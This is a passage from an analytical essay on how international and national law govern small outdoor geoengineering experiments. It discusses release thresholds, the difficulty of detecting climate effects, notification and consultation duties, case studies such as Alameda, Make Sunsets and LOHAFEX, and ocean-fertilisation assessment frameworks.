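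The thresholds also would not have applied to one of the best-known controversies of the time. In 2012 a project funded by a Haida village spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 km² of ocean west of British Columbia, to revive salmon stocks and earn carbon credits. Parson and Keith cite the project as a reason to act because it broke no international law. But they set thresholds only for methods that reduce sunlight and left the threshold for ocean projects open.

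### One kilogram and Mount Pinatubo

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C. A one-kilogram release is one 15-billionth of that weight. If cooling were proportional to weight, which is only roughly true, the kilogram would cool the Earth by about 0.03 billionths of a degree.

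A similar calculation converts the two thresholds into masses of sulphate. Morgan and Ricke cite an estimate that injecting 13,000 tons of sulphate a day into the stratosphere would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, a forcing of about 3.7 W/m². A single day's supply would contribute 1/365 of that to the yearly average, or about 0.01 W/m². Parson and Keith's upper threshold is therefore equivalent to one day of a full-scale programme. Their lower threshold is equivalent to a little over a tonne of sulphate, about a thousand times as much as a one-kilogram test. Estimates of the sulphate needed vary several-fold, so these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

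### The National Academies' limits

In 2021, the National Academies' committee proposed that a single experiment release no more than 1,000 kg of material and change the average global temperature by no more than a ten-millionth of a degree. Under the proposal, all experiments worldwide could together release no more than 10,000 kg a year and change the temperature by no more than a millionth of a degree. The committee calculated the temperature changes over 100 years so that it could compare cloud tests, whose particles last for days, with stratospheric tests, whose particles last for a year or more.

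The temperature limit deals with effects on the climate, and the weight limit with effects on health and the environment. The weight limit is safe only if the material is fairly inert and not very toxic. The committee assumed this but also wanted sponsors to check it. To show how low the weight limit is, the committee pointed out that an aircraft in trouble may dump up to 53,000 kg of fuel, and that Americans used more than 100 million kg of fireworks in 2017. These comparisons show what society tolerates, but they are of little use for judging effects in the stratosphere, where particles stay up much longer than firework smoke.

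Morgan and Ricke, and Parson and Keith, would exempt a small enough experiment from most new controls. The National Academies committee instead treated its thresholds as upper limits. An experiment below them would still need a permit and an impact assessment, and officials would weigh its scientific value and its possible local effects, such as too much salt in a sensitive habitat. Nobody could run a larger experiment until a review, due within five years of the start of a research programme, had set new limits. This process is slower for researchers, but it covers local harm that a global average doesn't show.

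More recently, the European Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor experiments, while allowing small, controlled ones under the right conditions. Parson and Keith likewise proposed permitting small experiments and prohibiting large ones.

### Why small tests cannot show how the climate responds

An experiment within any of these limits can show how particles clump together, react with ozone or change the droplets in a cloud, but not what solar geoengineering would do to the climate. The experiment's effect on the climate would be too small to distinguish from natural variation between years.

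A simplified calculation shows how severe the problem is. Suppose that the global temperature varies naturally with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and that each year is independent of the others. The average of *n* years then has a standard error of 0.1/√*n*. Scientists usually want a change *d* to be at least two standard errors before they call it real, so they need *d* = 0.2/√*n*, which gives

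*n* = (0.2 / *d*)² years.

A test has to last a hundred times longer to detect an effect ten times smaller, so a change of 0.1 °C takes four years to detect and a change of 0.01 °C takes 400.

In practice it would probably take longer still. The oceans store heat, so each year's temperature depends partly on the year before, and the researchers would also have to know how much the planet would have warmed without the test. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, partly hid even Pinatubo's cooling, which Morgan and Ricke estimate would otherwise have been 0.6 to 0.7 °C. Rainfall in a single region varies more than the average global temperature, and changes in rainfall are among the effects people fear most.

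Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that nobody could test the climate's response to stratospheric geoengineering without implementing it at full scale. A year later, Douglas MacMynowski and colleagues found that a weaker test has to run longer to give an equally precise answer. These findings do not rule out learning something from a smaller test. But a test that cooled the Earth by 0.1 °C for four years would have a fifth of the effect of the Pinatubo eruption, last much longer, and involve everyone on Earth. It would be sensible to treat such a test as a deployment when deciding whether to approve it.

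The calculation also casts doubt on some of the reasoning behind the thresholds. In Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013), Parson described 0.01 W/m² as about the smallest change detectable by monitoring the climate for a decade or so. A forcing of that size would eventually change the global temperature by at most about 0.01 °C, which would take centuries to detect from temperature alone. The Academies' committee set its limit for one experiment at a hundredth of what it considered detectable, which implies that it thought scientists could detect a change of 0.00001 °C. Even if the averaging over a century means that this corresponds to 0.001 °C in a single year, the formula gives a detection time of 40,000 years. Both thresholds are therefore probably more cautious than their proposers supposed.

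The same natural variation makes false accusations hard to refute. Morgan and Ricke expected some people to blame unusual weather on small tests, and they cited American surveys in which more than a tenth of respondents thought the space programme was, or might be, a cause of climate change. They also proposed having instruments ready for the next big volcanic eruption, so that scientists could study the climate's response without a large experiment.

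### Splitting a programme into small tests

A sponsor who faces a limit on each experiment can divide a large release into several small ones. The Academies' limit on the worldwide total directly addresses this. The committee assumed at most ten experiments a year, so even if all ten reached the individual limit, they would stay within the total.

Splitting is not a practical route to deployment, because a sponsor would need 10,000 tests in one year, each at Parson and Keith's lower threshold, to reach the upper one. Deciding what counts as one experiment is a more realistic problem. Make Sunsets releases its sulphur dioxide balloon by balloon, and was still launching in February 2026, according to its own social media account. A regulator can handle this by adding up everything a sponsor releases in a year. Adding up global releases is much harder, because countries could approve tests without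 telling each other, and a secretive company might not report its own. The committee set its limits low partly for this reason.

In *Geoengineering*, a reply to Parson and Keith, the public ethics professor Hamilton (2013) argued that a few small tests, each below the threshold, could together make later use politically harder to stop. Limits in kilograms or watts do not address this cumulative effect, and Hamilton concluded that governance should come before research. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* points out that critics usually direct this slippery-slope argument at field experiments, however small, rather than at all research.

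Parson and Keith proposed a moratorium in which governments would firmly rule out large experiments, so that the public could tolerate small ones without fearing that they would grow. But they also thought the ban could not be permanent, since the world might one day need geoengineering, and they left its length to negotiation. No international law yet prohibits even full deployment, so for now small tests are going ahead without the assurance that the moratorium was meant to provide.

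The record so far does not settle whether research leads to deployment. Opponents or sponsors have cancelled three planned outdoor experiments, including SCoPEx, so research can be stopped. But the British government has committed £57 million to the field, and Stardust's investors presumably expect someone to buy its product. In *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, Andow (2023) proposes treating the worry as a case for precaution. Critics would then presumably need to show only a serious possibility that research will lead to a harmful deployment. A limit on total releases answers the physical objection well, but Hamilton's objection requires a separate decision about who may authorise anything larger.

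### Purpose or effect

Many researchers find it unreasonable to regulate a test that affects the air less than a passing aircraft does. Parson and Keith write that activities such as single flights, fish farms and sewage outfalls can have more impact than a proposed experiment and face no comparable restriction. They add that a rule based on purpose is hard to enforce and gives people a reason to hide what they are doing. Morgan and Ricke thought that intent was often impossible to judge. Morgan, Nordhaus and Gottlieb later asked how anyone would separate geoengineering research from basic atmospheric science, and called using intent to do so "deeply problematic".

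An experiment's purpose does not change its immediate harm, since a kilogram of sulphur dioxide behaves the same way whoever releases it. But purpose is also evidence about later use. Unlike a transatlantic flight, a successful geoengineering test adds to knowledge of how to cool the planet and makes the next test easier.

Critics of using purpose as a test also rely on it. Parson and Keith want small experiments to appear in a public register, but they acknowledge that these count as geoengineering only because of their purpose. If purpose were ignored, the register would have to include every airline. Parson wrote in 2013 that accidental aerosol pollution might be masking as much as half of the heating from carbon dioxide, an effect far above the upper threshold of 0.01 W/m². A rule based only on effect would therefore put much of the world's industry under a moratorium on geoengineering.

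Researchers have more reason to hide their purpose when disclosing it leads to stricter review. A cloud researcher will avoid the word "geoengineering" if using it means years of review, but has much less reason to if it only means filling in a public form. Make Sunsets, which sells cooling, and Stardust, which hopes to sell its particles to governments, could hardly hide their purpose anyway. It therefore makes sense to base registration on an experiment's purpose and full approval on its physical effect. Experiments such as E-PEACE would still be difficult to classify. For those, a regulator could consider features that do not depend on intentions, such as whether the researchers are releasing a particle designed to reflect sunlight.

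## Telling and consulting other countries and the public

A public register helps outsiders only if sponsors fill it in early enough for others to react. Notification rules therefore have to specify whom the sponsor tells, what it discloses and how far in advance, and what the recipients may do with the information. Governments have written detailed rules of this kind mainly for rivers, power stations and factories near borders, and these rules only partly suit planetary experiments.

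### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the fullest sequence of steps. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that drafts rules for governments to adopt. Its articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of "significant" harm to another country, meaning harm that is more than detectable but not necessarily serious. They apply to activities with a small chance of causing disaster, but not to those with only a very small chance of causing significant harm short of disaster.

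The articles would therefore not apply to a one-kilogram release of mineral dust, however many people objected to it. Kennedy's memorandum covered much more because of its rule on allegations. The articles also require the harm to come from an activity's physical consequences, a condition the Commission added to exclude disputes over monetary and economic policy. They would probably also not cover damage from a program that copies itself across networks.

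If an assessment finds a significant risk, the state of origin must notify the states likely to suffer the harm, even if a private company is planning the activity. It must send them the assessment and the technical information behind it, including the raw data and its own analysis. If it later discovers that more states are at risk, it must notify them too.

The state of origin must then wait until the other state has replied or six months have passed before deciding whether to authorise the activity. The Commission thought six months was generally long enough for a government to study the data and reach its own conclusions.

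Either side can ask for consultations, and the two agree at the start how long these should last. They have to look for a solution based on an "equitable balance of interests", for which the articles list six groups of factors:

- the degree of risk, and the means of preventing or repairing the harm
- the importance of the activity to the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the other state
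- the risk to the environment, and the chances of restoring it
- how far each side is willing to pay for prevention
- whether the activity could bear the cost of prevention, take place elsewhere or give way to an alternative
- the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities at home

The Commission gave these factors no order or weight. The second factor fits research rather badly because it mentions only the advantages for the state of origin, whereas supporters of a climate experiment usually claim that the knowledge will benefit everybody. The list is open, so governments could consider that benefit, but they would have to agree on how much it was worth.

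If the consultations fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must still take the affected state's interests into account. The affected state gets information, time and a hearing, but not a veto, which the Commission reasoned any other rule would create. Rules on genetically modified organisms, by contrast, sometimes require the receiving country's prior consent.

A state that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds to fear significant harm can ask the state of origin to reconsider whether it has a duty to notify, and must give its reasons in writing. If the state of origin still sees no such duty, it must explain why in writing, and consult the other state if that state is not satisfied. During these consultations, the other state can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a temporary halt.

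This procedure matters most when the sponsor's forecast is wrong. If the United States had honestly assessed Starfish Prime using Van Allen's forecast, it might have concluded that it had no country to notify. Under the 2001 articles, Britain could have cited the objections of scientists such as Bernard Lovell to demand that the United States reconsider. But Britain would have had to document its grounds, and the Americans held most of the relevant data in 1962.

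States must keep sharing information while the activity is under way, and afterwards if it leaves something dangerous behind. They must also inform the people likely to be harmed, including those in other countries, and find out what they think. A state may withhold industrial secrets, intellectual property and information vital to its national security, but the Commission still expected it to describe the general risk and the type and extent of possible harm.

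The exception for industrial secrets could matter for companies such as Stardust, which for years did not say what its particles were made of. According to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026), Stardust has since released papers describing particles of amorphous silica, a common food additive, about half a micron across. Until then, a government could have told its neighbours, without naming the material, that a new particle might affect ozone, and foreign chemists would have found this very hard to check.

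### The legal standing of the articles

The International Law Commission recommended that governments turn the articles into a treaty, according to the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006). The Assembly only "took note" of them, writes Pemmaraju, the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). The Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on the text. In 2022 government lawyers were still debating whether to have one, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*.

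The articles therefore bind nobody in themselves, but some of the duties in them bind states as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. In 2015, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state whose assessment confirms a risk of significant transboundary harm must notify and consult in good faith with the state that might be harmed, where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The six-month wait has no comparable support, so a government that gave two months' notice would probably break no general rule of international law, as long as the notice was timely and it consulted in good faith.

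### When every country is a neighbour

Much of Europe has a binding treaty on the same subject, the Espoo Convention, which governments adopted in Finland in 1991. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Guidance on notification according to the Espoo Convention* reports that the treaty entered into force in September 1997 and had 43 parties in July 2009. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

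UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017) requires the state of origin to notify its neighbours as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. The state of origin sets a reasonable deadline for them to say whether they want to take part in the assessment. If a neighbour does not answer in time, the state of origin can carry on under its national law. If the neighbour does take part, its citizens must have the same opportunity to comment as those of the state of origin. The state of origin must later send the neighbour its final decision and the reasons for it.

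The Convention also provides a way to settle disagreements about the facts. If one country thinks that a project on the treaty's list will harm it and the other denies this, either can send the question to an inquiry commission of three experts. Each side appoints one, and those two choose the third. The commission can proceed even if one side refuses to appear, but its opinion is only advisory. The experts are supposed to report within two months, or four at most. Romania asked for the first such inquiry in 2004, over a Ukrainian shipping canal in the Danube delta, and the commission did not report until 2006.

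A planetary experiment would probably fall outside this treaty for three reasons. The treaty's list of activities, which includes oil refineries, motorways and farms with more than 3,000 pigs, contains no field experiments. Countries can agree to treat an unlisted activity as if it were listed, but the state of origin has to consent. The Convention also covers only activities that need a decision from a national authority, so a country would not have to notify others about an experiment that needs no permit at home. It also excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature", which rules out an experiment that affected every country in the same way, though one that harmed a particular neighbour could still qualify.

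The 2001 articles have no such exclusion, but the Commission expected most activities to involve only a few states. Where information might affect many states, it suggested sending it through an international organisation. That would solve the delivery problem, and the six-month period could run for every country at once.

Consultation is harder to extend to the whole world. The United Nations has 193 members, so a state of origin might have to consult 192 others. If each independently had a one per cent chance of asking for consultations, the chance that at least one would ask is 1 − 0.99¹⁹², or about 85 per cent. Any of them could also claim that it should have received notice and ask for a temporary halt. The articles limit such a halt to a reasonable period, but do not say how many successive requests would be reasonable. Balancing countries' interests would be just as awkward, since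 some might gain from an experiment that harmed others. A workable version would probably need a single notice to everyone, one fixed period for comments and one meeting at which governments could raise objections together.

Neither set of rules clearly protects the global commons. The 2001 articles define transboundary harm as harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, which include a foreign ship on the high seas but not the high seas themselves. In August 2025, the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, addressed this gap in a resolution titled *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. The resolution is not a treaty.

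Under the resolution, a state that learns of a risk of significant harm to the high seas, the deep seabed or the atmosphere outside national airspace must notify all other states, consult in good faith, and make the information public as far as possible. Any state may hold it responsible for a breach without showing damage of its own. These duties are much closer to what a planetary experiment requires, but the timing is vaguer than in 2001, because notice and consultation must only be "timely" and the state of origin has no fixed period to wait. The resolution also does not cover orbit, so an experiment like West Ford would still fall under the narrower Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty.

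### Reports that nobody can refuse

Some notification rules do not lead to consultation. One is the US Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1971. Anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States must report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), normally at least ten days before starting, and again when the work is over. NOAA's regulations expressly include releasing gases, dusts or aerosols to alter how much sunlight the Earth or its clouds absorb or reflect. Sponsors who knowingly fail to report can be fined up to $10,000.

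NOAA publishes the reports, but the Act gives it no power to refuse an experiment or impose conditions. Some reporting rules for large AI training runs also inform an authority without letting it forbid the run. Ten days' notice is too short for a foreign government to assess an experiment, and the Act does not require NOAA to tell one. The United States and Canada partly addressed this in 1975 by agreeing to exchange information about weather modification near their border, or elsewhere if it might significantly affect the other country.

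Even a light reporting duty depends on someone checking the reports. Geoengineering News reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has called for stronger federal oversight of weather modification. In May 2026 the House science committee followed up by asking NOAA for a briefing on cloud brightening and geoengineering, citing concerns about transparency.

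The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 contains a still weaker rule. Countries are to give notice voluntarily, beforehand if possible, of any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more. The notice gives the place, time and purpose of the blast, and the quantity and type of explosive. It helps prevent false accusations, because monitoring stations could mistake the shaking from a large mining explosion for a small nuclear test. The treaty has not entered into force, and even if it did, the recipients of a notice could not forbid the blast.

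Voluntary notice makes sense here because other countries will probably detect the explosion anyway, so a government gains by explaining it first. Sponsors of small geoengineering tests have no such incentive. Wake Smith and colleagues conclude in a 2026 study, summarised by Geoengineering News, that a covert stratospheric programme is plausible only on a very small scale. Satellites and the tracking of high-altitude aircraft would probably reveal anything large enough to affect the climate. If so, voluntary notice might work reasonably well for deployment, but for small experiments the public would depend on the sponsor's honesty or on a law with real penalties.

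### Alameda and Make Sunsets

In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began a cloud-brightening test in Alameda, spraying salt particles from the USS Hornet, a museum ship, to measure their size and spread. The researchers had made sure the test was lawful but, as Talati notes, they had no formal process for consulting the public and began their public engagement campaign only after the spraying had started and the press had reported it. Local officials and residents had not known the full scope of the work.

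The city paused the test in May, and the council stopped it for good in June. The city could do this because it controlled the site, which gave residents something closer to a veto than any foreign government has under the 2001 articles. In 2025 journalists at E&E News reported that the researchers had also been planning a much larger ocean test, over about 10,000 km², if the first stage went well. If the researchers had said so in Alameda, the local test would have been more controversial, but residents would have known what they were being asked to host.

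In 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of Make Sunsets, released two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without notifying the government or local communities or asking their consent. The public learned of the launches from the press that December. In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent as a reason. It is unclear whether a binding national law has followed.

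The launches released far too little material for Mexico to complain of physical harm. Agreements between governments would not have helped, because the launches took place in Mexico and its government did not know about them. A government can notify its neighbours only about experiments that its own laws require sponsors to report.

The company moved its launches to the United States, where it has filed reports under the 1971 Act. The Environmental Protection Agency was not satisfied with these and demanded information from the company in April 2025. The company replied and continued its launches. Several states have gone further than the federal government. According to Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills on solar geoengineering or weather modification since 2023, and three states have adopted bans. A report from the University of Houston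 Law Center instead recommends permits that would require monitoring, transparency and public engagement.

### Whether early disclosure stops harmless work

Many researchers fear that announcing an experiment early gives opponents time to stop it. SCoPEx, the Harvard balloon project, is their best example. The team proposed it publicly in 2014, openly called it solar geoengineering, and had an independent advisory committee from 2019, but never released any particles. Alameda's researchers, who said much less beforehand, sprayed for some weeks. An editorial in *Science* had made a similar point about West Ford. Talati reports that some scientists are now considering whether to be less open.

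But publishing SCoPEx's plans in scientific journals was not a substitute for talking early to the people who lived near the test site. Scientists had known about the project for years when the team proposed a test flight of its equipment, without any release, from Kiruna in northern Sweden. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, objected strongly. Talati, who was on the advisory committee, writes that the researchers called off the flight after this opposition and the committee's advice, whereas SRM360 says that the Swedish government cancelled it. The accounts may differ because the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew in March 2021.

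Late disclosure has done at least as much damage. It turned Alameda's council against a harmless test and led Mexico to announce a ban on the whole field. The SPICE project ended over a patent that the researchers could have declared at the start. Talati expects the backlash to be even stronger when hidden research comes to light.

This evidence is biased because it excludes tests that stayed secret. Some other tests were disclosed too late for anyone to stop them. SRM360 lists a project named SATAN that launched high-altitude balloons in 2021 and 2022, one of which released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere. The public learned of the project only in 2023. Secrecy can therefore work for a sponsor who needs only one or two launches and no local partner, but it is a poor strategy for a programme that needs a site, public money and years of repeated tests.

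People who learn about the research in detail do not always oppose it. Geoengineering News describes a British public dialogue in which 52 people spent more than 17 hours in workshops and online sessions and heard from specialists. They supported more research, especially with computer models, but had clear concerns about deployment. The group was small, and few communities will get 17 hours of explanation.

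Part of what the researchers fear is delay, which a fixed procedure would reduce. In Alameda and Kiruna, nobody had settled beforehand who would hear objections, by what date, or who would then decide. The 2001 articles offer a better model for experiments that carry a real risk, because they give objectors a fixed period to respond but no automatic veto. A harmless test would need a response period of weeks rather than six months. The sponsor would still have to give notice before choosing a site and signing contracts, since people rarely trust a consultation that starts after the equipment has arrived.

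### Public registers in 2026

There is no official international register of geoengineering experiments. The closest substitute is SRM360's Outdoor Experiments Tracker. An accompanying 2025 overview counted nine outdoor activities to date, only a few of them unambiguously solar geoengineering experiments, and also covered cancelled and planned projects. SRM360 cannot compel Stardust or anyone else to supply information. Two opponents of geoengineering, the ETC Group, which campaigned against SPICE, and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, have also published a map of projects.

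US law requires weather modification projects to report to NOAA, but the requirement applies only in the United States, and most of the reports are about cloud seeding. In Britain, ARIA requires the outdoor projects it funds to publish an environmental impact assessment and consult communities near the site before they start.

Where sponsors have no duty to report experiments, people have to ask governments about them. In July 2026, Solar Geoengineering Updates reported the Scottish government's answer to a request for permits, monitoring data and environmental assessments on solar geoengineering. The government said it held none of these records and knew of no projects planned or deployed in Scotland. A small private launch could still have taken place without the government's knowledge.

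## Assessing the environmental effects of an experiment

Even with early notice of an experiment, other countries have little to discuss unless somebody has studied its likely effects. In 2010, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) first recognised a general duty to carry out such a study, but it let the country concerned decide most of what the study should contain.

### Where the duty to assess comes from

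In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume underground nuclear tests on two atolls in the South Pacific. That August New Zealand asked the ICJ to declare that France had to carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA) before testing. It also asked the court to hold that the tests were unlawful unless the assessment showed that they would put no radioactive material into the sea. New Zealand relied on a 1986 treaty on the South Pacific environment and on customary law.

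The court did not rule on either argument. New Zealand had tried to reopen a case from 1973, and the judges decided by 12 votes to 3 that the case had concerned only atmospheric tests. France had already exploded the first device by the time they dismissed the request on 22 September. Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote in dissent that the duty to assess was recognized enough for the court to take notice of it. He also thought France should have to show that its tests were safe, since it held the information.

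In April 2010, in the *Pulp Mills* case, the International Court of Justice held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. Argentina had complained about a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The state must complete the assessment before the work begins and monitor the effects afterwards. But the judges refused to shift the burden of proof, so Argentina still had to prove its claims.

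In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to assess cross-border environmental risks is not limited to industrial activities. It found that Costa Rica had broken this duty by building a road along a border river without first assessing the risk to Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. A state can therefore break the duty without harming anybody, which makes the duty useful for governing experiments, whose effects are often hard to prove.

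In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations over climate change. It said that the duty to assess environmental effects applies to the protection of the climate system, and that the cumulative effect of many acts by different states and companies can create a risk of significant harm. The opinion is not binding, and it deals with greenhouse gases rather than experiments. But the same reasoning could apply to a series of small geoengineering tests in several countries, none of which would pose a significant risk alone.

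These rulings give each state wide discretion. In *Pulp Mills* the court said that general international law does not specify the scope and content of an EIA, so each state decides them in its own laws or case by case, with due regard to the size of the project and its likely effects. The court also found that the rules Argentina had invoked did not oblige Uruguay to consult the people affected. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state to assess an activity's effects, but only "as far as practicable" and only if the state has reasonable grounds to expect serious effects.

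The state also decides whether the risk is large enough to need an EIA. A government that expects no significant harm could therefore avoid the study that might prove it wrong. The 2015 judgment partly addresses this problem by requiring a preliminary assessment of the risk, though the same government carries it out.

### The 2010 framework for ocean fertilisation

The parties to two treaties against dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, have written a much more detailed procedure. *The London Convention and Protocol* (Vivian and Del Savio, 2024) reports that the parties took up ocean fertilisation in 2007, after the Californian company Planktos announced a commercial iron experiment near the Galápagos Islands. In 2008 they agreed that ocean fertilisation should go ahead only as legitimate scientific research.

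Two years later they adopted a procedure for recognising such research. The International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, published it as *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010). The framework covers any activity intended mainly to stimulate the growth of plankton.

Under IMO's *Assessment Framework*, every experiment should go through the whole procedure, although a small one may need less information, and countries should not set their own thresholds to exempt small experiments. Parson and Keith, by contrast, would have exempted small tests from such a review.

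An initial assessment establishes whether the proposal is science. The sponsor states its hypotheses and methods and explains why it cannot reasonably get the answers another way. It also accepts peer review and commits to publishing the results. Nobody should gain financially from the experiment or its outcomes, except through future income from patented technology. This is a large exception, considering that a dispute over a patent application helped to stop SPICE's outdoor test. Proposals that fail the initial assessment cannot proceed without revision.

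In the next step, called problem formulation, the sponsor names its funders and any commercial interests, and describes what it will release, how much, where and when. It also writes an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the expected consequences, and lists the features of the ecosystem that need protection. Regulators can later compare these with the monitoring results.

The sponsor then ranks possible sites. A good site is suitable for testing the hypothesis, limits unwanted effects and lies away from areas of special value. The sponsor has to describe conditions at the site immediately before the experiment and over a longer period to distinguish harm from natural variation. Researchers had no such record for the region where Telstar measured unexplained electrons after Starfish Prime.

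Exposure assessment describes what happens to the added material in the water. It covers the depth and rate of release, the currents, and how the material settles or changes chemically. It includes any solvents and tracers as well as the nutrient, and considers other fertilisation experiments where relevant.

Effects assessment deals with how marine life responds. The framework lists ten kinds of possible harm, among them toxic algae, changes on the seabed, and oxygen loss as dead plankton sink and decay. Plankton blooms can also lead to the release of nitrous oxide and methane, which warm the climate. In "nutrient robbing", a bloom uses up nutrients that would have fed plankton downstream, which could reduce catches in a fishery far from the experiment.

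To characterise the risk, the assessors estimate the size and the likelihood of harm to each protected feature. The framework offers a matrix as one way to combine the two, with these results:

| Size of the harm | Risk if the harm is very likely | If moderately likely | If unlikely | If its probability is negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | High | Medium to high | Anywhere from low to high |
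| Moderate | High | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Mild | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

A severe harm with a negligible probability can fall into any category from high to low, so the matrix gives no guidance on the outcomes people fear most. According to the framework, both estimates will be "at best, semi-quantitative", and faint effects over a wide area and a long time may add up to more than strong effects that are brief and contained. Each country chooses how to combine the results into an overall conclusion, using anything from a written argument to formal decision analysis, so two careful regulators could reach different conclusions from the same data.

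Risk management is the last step before the decision. The government can limit the season, the place, the amount or the number of releases. The sponsor needs a plan for what to do if the impact hypothesis turns out to be wrong, which may include stopping the experiment. It also needs a monitoring programme that checks its compliance and its forecasts.

A government should approve the experiment only after all these steps, and only for a defined period and region. It should publish the assessment when it decides. It should also seek the consent of every country with jurisdiction over the area or within the region where the experiment might cause detectable changes. This goes further than the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which require only consultation. But Vivian and Del Savio note that national authorities carry out the assessments and that the framework is not binding, which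 is why the Haida iron project of 2012 could take place without an assessment.

### The LOHAFEX iron experiment

LOHAFEX was a joint experiment by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and India's National Institute of Oceanography. The institutes planned to spread about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate over 300 square kilometres of the South Atlantic to see whether the resulting plankton bloom would carry carbon into the deep sea. Their research ship, *Polarstern*, left Cape Town on 7 January 2009.

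Campaigners objected that the experiment would violate a decision from the year before, in which the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty called on governments to stop ocean fertilisation, except for small studies in coastal waters. The German environment ministry also objected. On 13 January, with the ship already at sea, the research ministry suspended the fertilisation and commissioned outside reviews of the environmental risks and the legal position from institutions including the British Antarctic Survey and the University of Kiel. The reviewers raised no decisive objection, and the ministry allowed the experiment to resume on 26 January.

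LOHAFEX would probably have passed the London framework, which did not yet exist. The two institutes were publicly funded and had no carbon credits to sell. Their question was hard to answer in a tank, because what happens to the carbon depends on hundreds of metres of water and on the animals that eat the plankton. They chose the core of an eddy, a large rotating mass of water, which would hold the patch together for weeks. This made the bloom easier to study and slowed the spread of the iron.

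Iron makes up about a fifth of the sulphate's weight, so the experiment added about four tonnes of iron over 300 square kilometres, or roughly 13 milligrams per square metre. An assessor would probably have put most of the possible harms in the "mild" or "negligible" rows of the matrix. The researchers also added the iron in two equal doses about three weeks apart, so they had time to cancel the second if the first had produced a toxic bloom.

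The expedition followed the patch for 39 days. Patrick Martin and colleagues reported in 2013 that chlorophyll doubled but the amount of carbon sinking out of the surface water did not increase. The water contained too little silicic acid for diatoms, which are algae with heavy, glass-like shells that sink easily. Small crustaceans ate much of what grew instead. The result was useful because it counted against using iron to store carbon in similar waters. It provides little evidence about effects after the ship left, and the 2010 framework lists the lack of long-term monitoring in earlier experiments among the gaps that an assessment should address.

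The reviews were quick, but they began only after the ship had sailed. The suspension delayed the scientists by less than two weeks, and they needed some of that time anyway to find a suitable eddy. A negative review would have wasted a season of preparation, so everyone involved was under pressure to find the experiment acceptable.

### New frameworks in 2026

People who want to store carbon in the sea are no longer mainly interested in iron. OSPAR, the body through which European governments protect the North-East Atlantic, counts more than fifty start-ups working on marine carbon removal by 2025 in its *Feeder Report 2026* (2026). Recent growth has come mainly from adding alkaline substances to seawater, which then absorbs more carbon dioxide, and from growing seaweed or sinking plant matter. The 2010 framework covers these methods only if their main purpose is to make plankton grow.

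Extending the ocean fertilisation framework to other methods took years. In 2024, the parties to the London treaties could agree only on further analysis, according to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025). By late 2025 they had a draft revision of the framework and drafts for alkalinity, biomass sinking and marine albedo modification (making the sea reflect more sunlight), as Shipping Australia (2025) reported.

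The parties adopted three frameworks at their meeting of 5 to 9 October 2026, for fertilisation, alkalinity and biomass sinking, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). None covers albedo modification. The new frameworks keep the general sequence of 2010, from initial screening through environmental assessment and risk management to a decision and later review. Governments can reopen an assessment when new information emerges. The parties also said that nobody should consider going beyond research until scientists know more.

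MundoMaritimo's *OMI adopta marcos para evaluar las actividades de investigación en geoingeniería marina* reports that governments adopted the new frameworks for assessing marine geoengineering research by resolution. The frameworks are therefore probably no more binding on governments than the old one was. A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol that would make assessment compulsory is still not in force. Some governments acted before the alkalinity framework was ready. The United States, for example, issued a permit for an ocean alkalinity trial in 2025.

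### Assessment under the High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty, also called the BBNJ Agreement, took effect on 17 January 2026 and binds its parties. It protects marine life in areas beyond national jurisdiction, and its rules on environmental assessment apply to planned activities there, whatever technique they use.

A government must first screen an activity under its control if the effects may be more than minor or transitory, or if they are "unknown or poorly understood". The second condition would cover many field experiments, since people often run them to find out what the effects are. Screening includes describing the activity's purpose, location, duration and intensity, and making a first analysis of its impacts, including cumulative ones.

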